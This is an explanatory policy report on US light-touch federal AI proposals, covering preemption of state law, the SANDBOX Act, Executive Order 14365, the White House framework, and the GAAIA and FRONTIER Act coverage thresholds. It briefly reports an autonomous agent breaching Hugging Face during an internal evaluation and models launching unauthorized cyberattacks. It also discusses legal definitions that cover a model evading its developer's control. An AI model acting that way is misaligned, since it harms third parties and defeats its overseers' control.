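# Frontier AI Safety and Transparency in Light-Touch Federal AI Proposals

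## Light-touch federal AI proposals and the risks at issue

Light-touch AI proposals are plans for United States federal policy that prioritize faster AI development and add few new rules for the companies that build AI. Members of Congress and the White House have put forward a series of them since 2025, but Congress had enacted none by early December 2026. Most would also replace state AI laws with one national policy, which has been the most disputed part of the proposals. AI technology changed considerably over the same period. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes models that solve complex problems independently and have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorized. The practical question about each proposal is therefore which protections against disaster it would leave in place.

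### What the label covers

"Light-touch" and "innovation-first" are political labels that no statute defines. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has called his AI agenda "light-touch" since 2025. "Innovation-first" describes the aim of the same approach. The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence of March 20, 2026 uses the phrase "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

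The White House framework is about as clear an example of a light-touch proposal as exists. The law firm Steptoe lists its seven objectives: override burdensome state AI laws, protect children, strengthen communities, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship, enable innovation, and train the workforce. None of the seven headings mentions catastrophic risk. The administration wants existing regulators to handle any oversight, with no new federal AI body. Not all Republican proposals are light-touch. At about the same time, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on chatbot developers and let private parties sue.

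The two best-known House texts would restrain the states, as the light-touch camp wants, but would also bind the largest developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act (GAAIA), on June 4, 2026. On July 23 they introduced its frontier-safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The timing reflects a shift in the whole debate, which *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unprecedented cyber capabilities. Before that, Bullock writes, the White House had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws.

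### The case for a light touch

Competition with China comes up first in nearly every statement. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed GAAIA, said America should lead the world in AI and "not regulate ourselves into falling behind China". The argument is that rules slow American developers while Chinese developers carry no such burden. The strength of this argument depends on the rule. A large developer can post a safety plan on its website in very little time, but it could lose a lead if it had to hold back a finished model for months of testing.

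The argument that differing state rules are costly is the one that has been quantified. In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, more than nine-tenths, is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate is mostly a growth forecast and a poor measure of compliance costs. Broadband Breakfast points out that it also rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

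Wagener's analysis also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, but that count includes AI legislation of every kind. *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a November 2026 survey of states' frontier-safety rules by Tam, a Baker McKenzie lawyer, singled out California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut, so the patchwork of state rules on catastrophic risk involves about four states.

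Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that CCIA president Matt Schruers gave more concrete examples at a Washington panel on December 1. Some state laws require websites to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal data needed to do so. States may also define AI products differently, and small businesses could pull out of states where compliance gets too hard. These are real problems, but they mostly concern consumer services, and a small business is unlikely to pay to train a frontier model.

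Another worry is that lawmakers who write detailed rules now will get the technology wrong, and that their mistakes will bind companies long after the models have changed. A statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office makes the point more mildly, saying that regulation must keep pace "without undermining American innovation". Rapid change can also be an argument against restricting states. GAAIA would have frozen some state lawmaking for three years, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected at the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He argued that if nobody can foresee the risks, states need to stay free to respond to them.

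Much of the disagreement is about state laws, which supporters of a light touch see as a burden and critics see as insurance in case Congress doesn't act. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called state lawmakers a "backstop" when GAAIA came out. In an Annenberg survey cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said that government had done too little to regulate AI. The two sides have moved closer on the most serious risks. In November 2026 Cruz himself said he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

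### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of capability. Most of the bills identify these models by computing power because lawmakers need a measurable criterion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Act describes a foundation model as one that has learned from a broad data set, produces general output and adapts to many tasks.

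A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take a little over three years to reach a computing threshold of 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also chose a computing threshold for their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require federal testing before a model goes on the market.

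Computing power is an imperfect proxy for danger. If developers learn to reach the same capability with less computation, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation, but lowering it would take another act of Congress.

"Catastrophic risk" has a precise meaning in the bill too. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two harms: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of these things:

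- giving help that is not publicly available toward the development or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight or intervention, where the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

The definition excludes risk from information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. "Property" includes intangible property, but a fall in a company's share value does not count.

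The words "single incident" exclude harms that are large only in total. If criminals used a model to run a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no one incident would come near the threshold. A chatbot that harms teenagers one at a time is also excluded, however many it harms. These problems may be serious, but they are left to other laws.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, illustrates how the definition applies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke in during an internal OpenAI evaluation. A cyberattack without human oversight is plainly the kind of conduct the definition covers, and it would not matter that OpenAI had not released the model, since the definition includes a developer's own use. Careful lawyers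 could disagree about the remaining requirement, that the breach could foreseeably have led to harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), came seven weeks earlier and left cyber weapons off its list of weapons, so the July bill is broader on that point. But the July bill is narrower in two other ways, because the June draft had no single-incident condition and excluded only lawful federal activity.

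### How much force each kind of text has

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill, meaning a proposed statute that a member of Congress has formally introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, the Science Committee. It imposes no obligations until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire and would have to be reintroduced in the next Congress to be considered again.

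GAAIA is a discussion draft, which its sponsors circulate for comment and expect to change before introducing a bill. The bill number and the statement of purpose are still blank on its first page. The SAFE AI Act is even less detailed, since only an outline exists. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released it on November 19, 2026 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline includes mandatory safety frameworks and incident reporting, but the legislative text is still to come, so nobody can yet check its definitions or look for loopholes.

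An executive order takes effect without Congress, but it directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state's law. President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 instead pressures states by directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and by denying states with "onerous" AI laws access to part of a federal broadband fund. Another order, from June 2026, invites developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, as Obernolte and Trahan noted in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers can decline the review. Executive orders are also easy to undo, and Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI soon after returning to office.

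Legislative recommendations, such as the White House framework of March 2026, are requests to Congress and impose no requirements on developers. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing". According to AP, the accord relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors who assess safety. A company that violated the accord would face embarrassment and perhaps harsher treatment from Congress, but the accord carries no legal penalty.

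### Preemption: floors, ceilings and sunsets

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It can happen automatically, when a company cannot obey both a state rule and a federal one. The dispute in AI policy is about express preemption, in which Congress writes a clause forbidding states to regulate a subject, either entirely or beyond a certain point.

A federal floor displaces only weaker state rules, while a ceiling also displaces stronger ones. Illinois, for example, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers' compliance from 2028. If Congress required developers only to publish a safety plan, Illinois could keep its audits under a floor but would lose them under a ceiling, with no federal audit to replace them. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers, but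 Trahan has since proposed turning that clause into a floor.

A sunset clause sets an expiry date for all or part of a law, and how well it protects the states depends on which parts expire. Under GAAIA, both the freeze on state laws and the federal transparency and audit requirements would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

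### Where the proposals stand

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) argues that Trump's veto power leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

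Obernolte had hoped for quicker progress, and in September he talked of a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a combined package ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Instead, Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without him. Senate negotiators drafted a text that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

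The table includes the main binding proposals alongside the light-touch ones, since each side now negotiates against the other.

| Date | Proposal | Author | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 (vote) | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Republicans in Congress | Clause in a budget bill | Dead; the Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Dec. 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | President Trump | Directs federal agencies | In effect; repeals no state law |
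| March 20, 2026 | National Policy Framework for AI | White House | Recommendations to Congress | Not enacted |
| Early June 2026 | Order on 30-day model reviews | President Trump | Executive order; voluntary for developers | In effect |
| June 4, 2026 | GAAIA | Obernolte, Trahan | Discussion draft | Split into separate bills; none on the House floor by mid-September |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Trahan | Bill | In committee |
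| July 23, 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Bill | In committee |
| Sept. 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Bill | Introduced in both chambers; not enacted |
| Sept. 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Senators of both parties | Draft, not introduced | Talks stalled in late September |
| Sept. 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Trump and six company heads | Voluntary accord | Signed; no legal penalty |
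| Nov. 19, 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Section-by-section summary | No bill text yet; Obernolte has not signed on |
| Nov. 19, 2026 | SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Outline | No bill text yet |

Two proposals share the name SAFE AI Act. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, used the name in July 2026 for a model-testing process under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards.

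### Questions to put to any such text

In a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published in September, an advocacy coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute demanded, at minimum, safety standards that government writes and enforces, independent audits that developers cannot refuse, and a federal floor that leaves states free to go further. Anyone who wants a single national rulebook will reject the floor, so it helps to establish what a proposal does before debating whether it does enough.

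1. **Duties.** What must a developer do under this text that it could lawfully refuse to do today?
2. **Coverage and disclosure.** Which companies and models fall inside the thresholds, do models that a company uses only internally count, and what must the company publish about them?
3. **Incident reports.** Which events must a developer report, to whom, and how fast? Does an accident during testing count?
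4. **Testing.** Who examines a model besides the company that built it, and can the company decline, or release the model before the results are in?
5. **Audits and penalties.** Who checks that a developer follows its own safety plan, and who pays the checker? How large is the fine next to the company's revenue, and can any official order a model stopped?
6. **State law.** Which state protections disappear, for how long, and does a federal duty at least as strong replace each one? This question decided Bullock's verdict on GAAIA, the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had yet proposed and still, because of the state laws it would sweep away, net-negative as written.

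## What the light-touch texts require of frontier developers

A federal text puts a duty on a frontier developer only if it has legal force, directs the developer to do something, and attaches a consequence to refusing. Light-touch texts contain plenty of mandatory language that fails one of these conditions. Readers can learn much of what a text requires of developers by checking who must obey each "shall" or "must". President Trump's executive order of December 2025 uses "shall" throughout, but to direct federal officials. The White House framework of March 2026 mostly uses "should", nearly always to recommend action by Congress. Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act would impose duties on companies, but only on those that ask the government to excuse them from a rule.

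These texts require almost nothing of frontier developers on catastrophic risk. The administration would not necessarily call that a defect, since it argues that existing agencies and laws are enough.

### The moratorium and the Uniformity Act

The clearest case is the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Republicans tried to pass in the 2025 budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models and systems, and it imposed no safety duties on developers. The National Retail Federation, which supported the clause, understood it to cover "both future and existing" state laws, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

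The moratorium's coverage of future state laws mattered most for catastrophic risk. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025, and California enacted its frontier-safety law, SB 53, that September. Had the moratorium become law, California could still have passed SB 53 but could not have enforced it until 2035.

Supporters of a ten-year pause on state rules, such as the National Association of Manufacturers, wanted to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork," and the pause would have given Congress time to write national rules. But a company that faces no state rules for ten years has little reason to accept a federal rule in year two, and Congress could let the decade pass without writing one. Anyone who wants to trade state laws for federal duties therefore has good reason to put both in the same bill.

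CSET, a technology-policy research center at Georgetown University, counts at least two failed attempts by Congress to enact a moratorium on state AI laws. Lawmakers also tried an indirect approach that would have limited certain federal funds to states that did not enforce their AI laws.

The American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act takes a similar approach over a shorter period. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would create uniformity mainly by suspending enforcement of state rules for five years.

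### Cruz's framework and the SANDBOX Act

Ten weeks after the Senate vote, Cruz released a "Legislative Framework for American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, a supportive account from a free-market think tank, lists its five pillars: unleash innovation and growth, protect free speech, prevent a patchwork of burdensome regulation, stop "nefarious uses of AI against Americans", and defend human value and dignity. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) confirms that the patchwork meant state regulation, so Cruz kept the moratorium's aim.

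The pillars in Cruz's framework are aims for later bills and place no obligations on companies. The pillar on nefarious uses comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk, because it would certainly cover a terrorist who used a model to design a pathogen. It applies less clearly to a model that escapes its developer's control, because there may be no nefarious user. Cruz instead stressed the danger of a Chinese victory in the AI race, which he said risked "an order built on surveillance and coercion", as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*.

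The SANDBOX Act was the first bill from the framework. In a regulatory sandbox, a government relaxes some rules for a limited time so companies can test new products. Britain started one for financial technology in 2016, Arizona and Wyoming copied it in 2019, and Utah opened one to every industry in 2021.

Under the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for a waiver of federal regulations that get in its way. The process would run as follows:

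1. The company names each rule it wants waived, describes the foreseeable risks of waiving it, and explains how it would reduce those risks and why the benefits outweigh them.
2. OSTP has 14 days to send the application to every agency that enforces one of the rules.
3. Each agency has 90 days to decide, and can ask for 30 more. If it misses the deadline, OSTP presumes that it has no objection.
4. If an agency refuses, the company can appeal to the director of OSTP, who can approve the waiver anyway.
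5. The company signs an agreement on how it will limit the risks. The waiver then lasts two years, and the company can renew it four times, for ten years in all.

The director could also propose waivers on his own initiative, and other companies could then apply to use them.

In return for a waiver, companies would have to tell consumers that they were in the program and, where relevant, that the product was still being tested. They would also have to keep records, send OSTP regular reports on risks, and notify the government of harmful incidents within 72 hours. If a company broke its agreement and did not fix the problem within 30 days, OSTP could revoke the waiver.

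A frontier developer that never applied would have none of these obligations. Few federal regulations hinder the training of frontier models, so the most likely applicants are companies that want to put AI into products that agencies already regulate, such as medical devices.

The bill's definitions of risk are also poorly suited to catastrophes. A "health and safety risk" must be "likely to cause" bodily harm, death or a substantial effect on someone's health. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping somebody carry out a biological attack that killed a million people would have an expected toll of a thousand deaths, but nobody would say that the model was likely to cause them. "Risk of economic damage" covers only "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, which would leave out a cyberattack that erased a bank's records. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic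 risk handles both cases better because it covers foreseeable and material risks and includes intangible property.

The SANDBOX Act could matter more if Congress later passed a frontier-safety law. Its waivers could apply to almost any agency rule, including one that Congress had expressly ordered the agency to write. If the Commerce Department wrote frontier-safety regulations, a developer could apparently apply for a waiver, and OSTP could grant it over Commerce's objection. Congress could prevent this with a sentence in the new law. Duties written into the statute itself would survive even without that sentence, but many of the details that make a safety law work end up in regulations. The OSTP director would also send Congress a yearly list of rules to amend or repeal, which Congress would consider under a fast-track procedure that limits House floor debate to two hours.

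Critics of the bill worried most about favoritism. Belanger (2025), in *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*, reported their warning that big technology companies could make "sweetheart" deals with the administration to escape safety laws. The appeal procedure gives this warning some basis, since an office that answers to the president would make the final decision. But officials don't have this power yet, so the warning is only about how they might use it.

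Cruz said at a hearing on the day he introduced the bill that a sandbox is "not a free pass" and that AI companies would have to follow "the same laws as everyone else", according to Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). That is true of much of the law. Consumers would keep their existing rights to sue for damages, and a waiver would give no immunity for crimes it did not identify. But the government could not enforce a waived rule against a company that kept to its agreement, though it could still enforce that rule against companies without a waiver.

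### The December 2025 order and the FCC

Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has more legal force than anything Cruz has proposed because it is already in effect, but it places no duties on developers. Apart from the provisions on the litigation task force and the broadband funds, it directs the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and every agency that awards discretionary grants. The grant-making agencies must consider requiring states to promise not to enforce conflicting AI laws for as long as the grant runs. A state's frontier-safety law could therefore go unenforced even if no court had ruled against it.

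The instruction to the FCC is the only part of the order that could lead to a safety duty for developers. The FCC's chairman must open a proceeding on whether the country needs a single standard for what AI developers report and disclose. Such a standard would override conflicting state laws. The chairman could comply by opening the proceeding and deciding that no standard is needed. Trump also didn't specify what the standard should contain, so the FCC could require developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, or only to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

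The FCC's deadline falls 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes a list of onerous state laws. That list was due by March 11, 2026, so publication on that date would have given the FCC until June 9. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on November 29, named the order, the White House framework and a proposed FTC statement as the year's main attempts to override state AI laws, but still no FCC standard. If the FCC adopted one, it would probably have to defend it in court, because its governing statute covers communications by wire and radio and was not written for AI models.

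The FTC has moved further. Trump gave it 90 days to explain when federal law against deceptive practices overrides state laws that alter an AI model's "truthful outputs". On July 1, 2026, almost four months after that deadline, the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a draft. Under the draft's theory, a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy and civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

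Colorado's experience suggests that a state may back down before the legal question is settled. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and Colorado replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. According to EPIC, the replacement drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The original law addressed algorithmic discrimination, so its loss offers little direct evidence about catastrophic risk. But a state that wants to enforce a frontier-safety law could face the same lawsuits and threat to its grants.

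In the order, Trump also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel AI developers to disclose or report information in ways that violate the First Amendment. But the First Amendment binds the federal government too, so an argument that defeated a state's disclosure rule could defeat a similar FCC rule. The administration would need to explain why the federal rule was different, for example because it required plain facts and the state's rule did not.

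### What the White House framework says about frontier risk

Section 8 of the December order called for a legislative recommendation, which the White House published in March 2026 as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. One item in the framework asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have "sufficient technical capacity to understand frontier AI model capabilities" and any related security considerations, and that they make plans to mitigate potential concerns in consultation with frontier developers. The framework is often said to ignore frontier risk, which is wrong if taken literally.

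The item is easy to miss because it is in the part about strengthening American communities, after recommendations on electricity bills, data-center permits and scams against the elderly, and just before one on grants for small businesses. CSET judges that frontier risks "are not a major focus of the document", and it's hard to disagree.

The item's effect would depend on how developers behaved. Congress would give the agencies staff and money to study the models and plan, but the item mentions developers only as parties to consult. They could decline a meeting, withhold a model or release it the next day without breaking any rule. Better technical staff would still help the agencies notice more and advise the president sooner. But some of the most important evidence about a frontier model comes from its developer's internal tests, and the framework gives no agency a right to see the results.

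In the same document's recommendations on children, the White House asks Congress to require platforms that minors are likely to use to add features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Platforms would be bound only if Congress passed a law, but the White House was evidently willing to propose new duties on companies when it thought them justified. For frontier models, it recommended a capability for the government and no duty on companies.

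The framework's recommendation against a new federal AI body also bears on catastrophic risk, though it doesn't mention it. Congress could follow that recommendation and still give an existing department new powers over frontier models, but the framework proposes no such powers and favors industry-led standards.

Second, Congress should stop states from regulating AI development, which the White House calls "inherently interstate" and important to foreign policy and national security. States also should not be able to penalize a developer when a third party uses its model unlawfully. Both limits would affect frontier safety laws. A law that makes developers plan for catastrophic risk regulates development, so the first limit would cover it. Under the second, a state could not penalize a developer because a terrorist used its model to help build a weapon. States would keep their general laws,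 including those on fraud and consumer protection, and would still control zoning and their own use of AI.

There is a reasonable case for making catastrophic risk a federal responsibility. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, opposes broad preemption but would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave matters like deepfakes and children's safety to the states, as Keith reported from the December 2026 panel. This division protects people only if the federal government acts on the risks assigned to it. CSET reads the framework as signaling that the administration would prefer Congress to ban states from regulating in these areas and then not regulate them itself.

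CSET also treats the framework as an opening position in a negotiation, which seems fair. The White House published it shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, and some Republicans changed their positions afterwards.

In the table, "binding" means the text would require a company to act if it became law, and "recommended" means it only urges someone to act. The SANDBOX Act entries concern consumer harm in general because the bill's duties are not specific to frontier models.

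| Text | Disclosure duty | Incident duty | Testing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| SANDBOX Act (2025) | Binding, for waiver holders only | Binding, for waiver holders only | Absent | Binding: loss of the waiver |
| Executive Order 14365 (2025) | Absent; the FCC must consider a standard | Absent; the FCC's standard could include reporting | Absent | Absent for developers |
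| White House framework (2026) | Absent | Absent | Absent for developers; technical capacity recommended for security agencies | Absent |

### Republican senators who went further

Senator Blackburn's TRUMP AI AMERICA Act, a Republican draft released two days before the White House framework, combines preemption with duties on developers. According to CSET, it would place a duty of care on AI developers and override state laws only where they conflict with its own protections. Despite its name, it differs from the president's plan on both points. The draft would also end Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Blackburn had helped to defeat the earlier attempts at a moratorium.

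A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. It can cover dangers that legislators didn't think to list, which helps when technology changes quickly. It is weaker in catastrophic cases because companies usually become liable after the harm has happened. The threat of a $10 million judgment gives a company a strong reason to be careful, but a company can't lose more than it is worth, so the threat of a judgment above that amount adds no further deterrent. Rules that apply before release, such as mandatory tests, do not have this problem.

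Cruz himself moved toward a duty of care. A year after he introduced the SANDBOX Act, he was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, over the Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and sent government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", which would largely determine what the duty required of developers.

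The negotiators were also still deciding which dangers to cover. Cruz wrote that he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Read strictly, his phrase leaves out cyberattacks and loss of control, the two dangers that the Hugging Face breach had just illustrated. He may have been using shorthand, and no text had been published to check it against when Stan described the draft in mid-September. Cruz had canceled one committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

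When the talks stalled at the end of September, Everett and Gold reported that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Within days, a separate attempt also failed. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican had blocked Senator Warner's AI safety bill, while two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate. The SANDBOX Act is thus still the main bill from Cruz's light-touch framework. Cruz's later position on catastrophic risk appears only in press reports and public statements.

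### Are existing agencies and laws enough?

Civil-society groups judged the White House framework harshly, but many of their complaints were not about frontier safety. EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026) calls it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", and its detailed criticisms concern privacy, weak protection for children, and state laws that would disappear. These criticisms support the claim that the framework is generous to AI companies, but they offer little help in judging whether it deals adequately with a model that could assist in a biological attack. The coalition letter that ARI published in September 2026 was more relevant because it demanded safety standards that government writes and enforces.

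On September 14, 2026, Trump said that existing authorities give the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Reuters took this to mean that he would not sign a bill with new AI rules. Thune disagreed the same day, telling reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race".

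Trump's position has some merit. Murder, extortion and attacks with biological weapons are crimes whatever tools the criminal uses. Regulators who know an industry well may also write better rules for it than a new AI agency could. A medical device that contains AI is still a medical device, for example, and the Food and Drug Administration already understands how medical devices fail.

The argument is weaker for frontier models because they are general-purpose. Until somebody builds a model into a medical device, a car or a trading system, there may be no industry regulator responsible for it. The Hugging Face breach happened at this stage, during an internal evaluation.

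Criminal law is also limited because federal hacking law generally punishes people who gain access intentionally. If an autonomous agent breaks into a company that nobody told it to attack, prosecutors may struggle to find a person with the necessary intent. Members of both parties apparently think existing law doesn't clearly cover such cases. Crowell & Moring lists two bills that would create new grounds for suing the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking, one from Trahan and one from Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat.

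Existing law also gives the government little information in advance. No federal statute requires a frontier developer to write or publish a safety plan, or to report losing control of a model. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, so it could pursue a developer that published a safety plan and then ignored it. But it could not pursue a developer on that basis if the developer had published no plan, so under existing law alone, cautious lawyers might advise developers to publish less.

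## Which developers must publish safety information, and what

GAAIA and the FRONTIER Act would require at least the largest developers to publish safety information, rather than leaving the decision to their lawyers. Under both bills, a company that has never trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations would have no obligations, however rich it is. Both bills divide the remaining companies by financial size and require more of the bigger ones.

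### Coverage thresholds

GAAIA uses revenue in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act uses revenue in the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month, and for its upper tiers also counts spending on AI development.

| Text | Tier | Money test | Safety documents owed to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAIA | Frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue | Transparency report at each release |
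| GAAIA | Large | Over $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports and a safety framework |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer | None | Transparency report at each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Transparency reports, a safety framework and a redacted audit report |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | The same documents; a licensed outside body also judges the framework |

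Developers in every tier would also have to report serious safety incidents to the government.

GAAIA's $500 million revenue threshold would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Hendrix. Its $50 million threshold is more unusual. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with state laws, notes that California, New York and Illinois set no revenue minimum for their basic duties. Obernolte and Trahan dropped the $50 million minimum in July.

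Three invented developers show how the tests work. The first two have trained models above the computing threshold.

The first company earns $100 million a year and spends $700 million a year on AI. It earns too little to have to publish a safety framework under GAAIA, but it would have to publish a transparency report because it passes the $50 million threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, its three-year totals at this rate would be $300 million in revenue and $2.1 billion in spending, so it is "large" and must publish a framework. Starting from zero, it would reach the $1 billion spending threshold in about a year and a half.

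The second earns $3 billion and spends $5 billion a year. Over three years it earns $9 billion and spends $15 billion, which makes it "very large" under the FRONTIER Act and "large" under GAAIA.

The third developer trains a capable model with 6×10^25 operations, which is 60% of the 10^26 threshold. Neither text covers it, whatever the company earns. If the developer later used more than 4×10^25 operations for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the total would pass the threshold and the model would count as a frontier model. If the developer also had another model above the threshold, it would be a frontier developer, but its framework would have to cover only that other model.

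The FRONTIER Act's spending test is an improvement for companies like the first one, because a developer can build a dangerous model long before it has many customers. But the bill requires both revenue and spending, which leaves a gap. A laboratory that raised $3 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would not be a frontier developer under GAAIA. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to publish a transparency report when it released a model, but if it never released one, it would not have to publish anything about safety. A laboratory with paying customers would soon meet the revenue requirement, since $50 million over three years is only about $17 million a year.

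The change also excludes some companies that GAAIA would have covered. A manufacturer with $20 billion in revenue that spent $300 million a year on a frontier model would be "large" under GAAIA, but its three-year spending of $900 million would fall just short of the FRONTIER Act's test.

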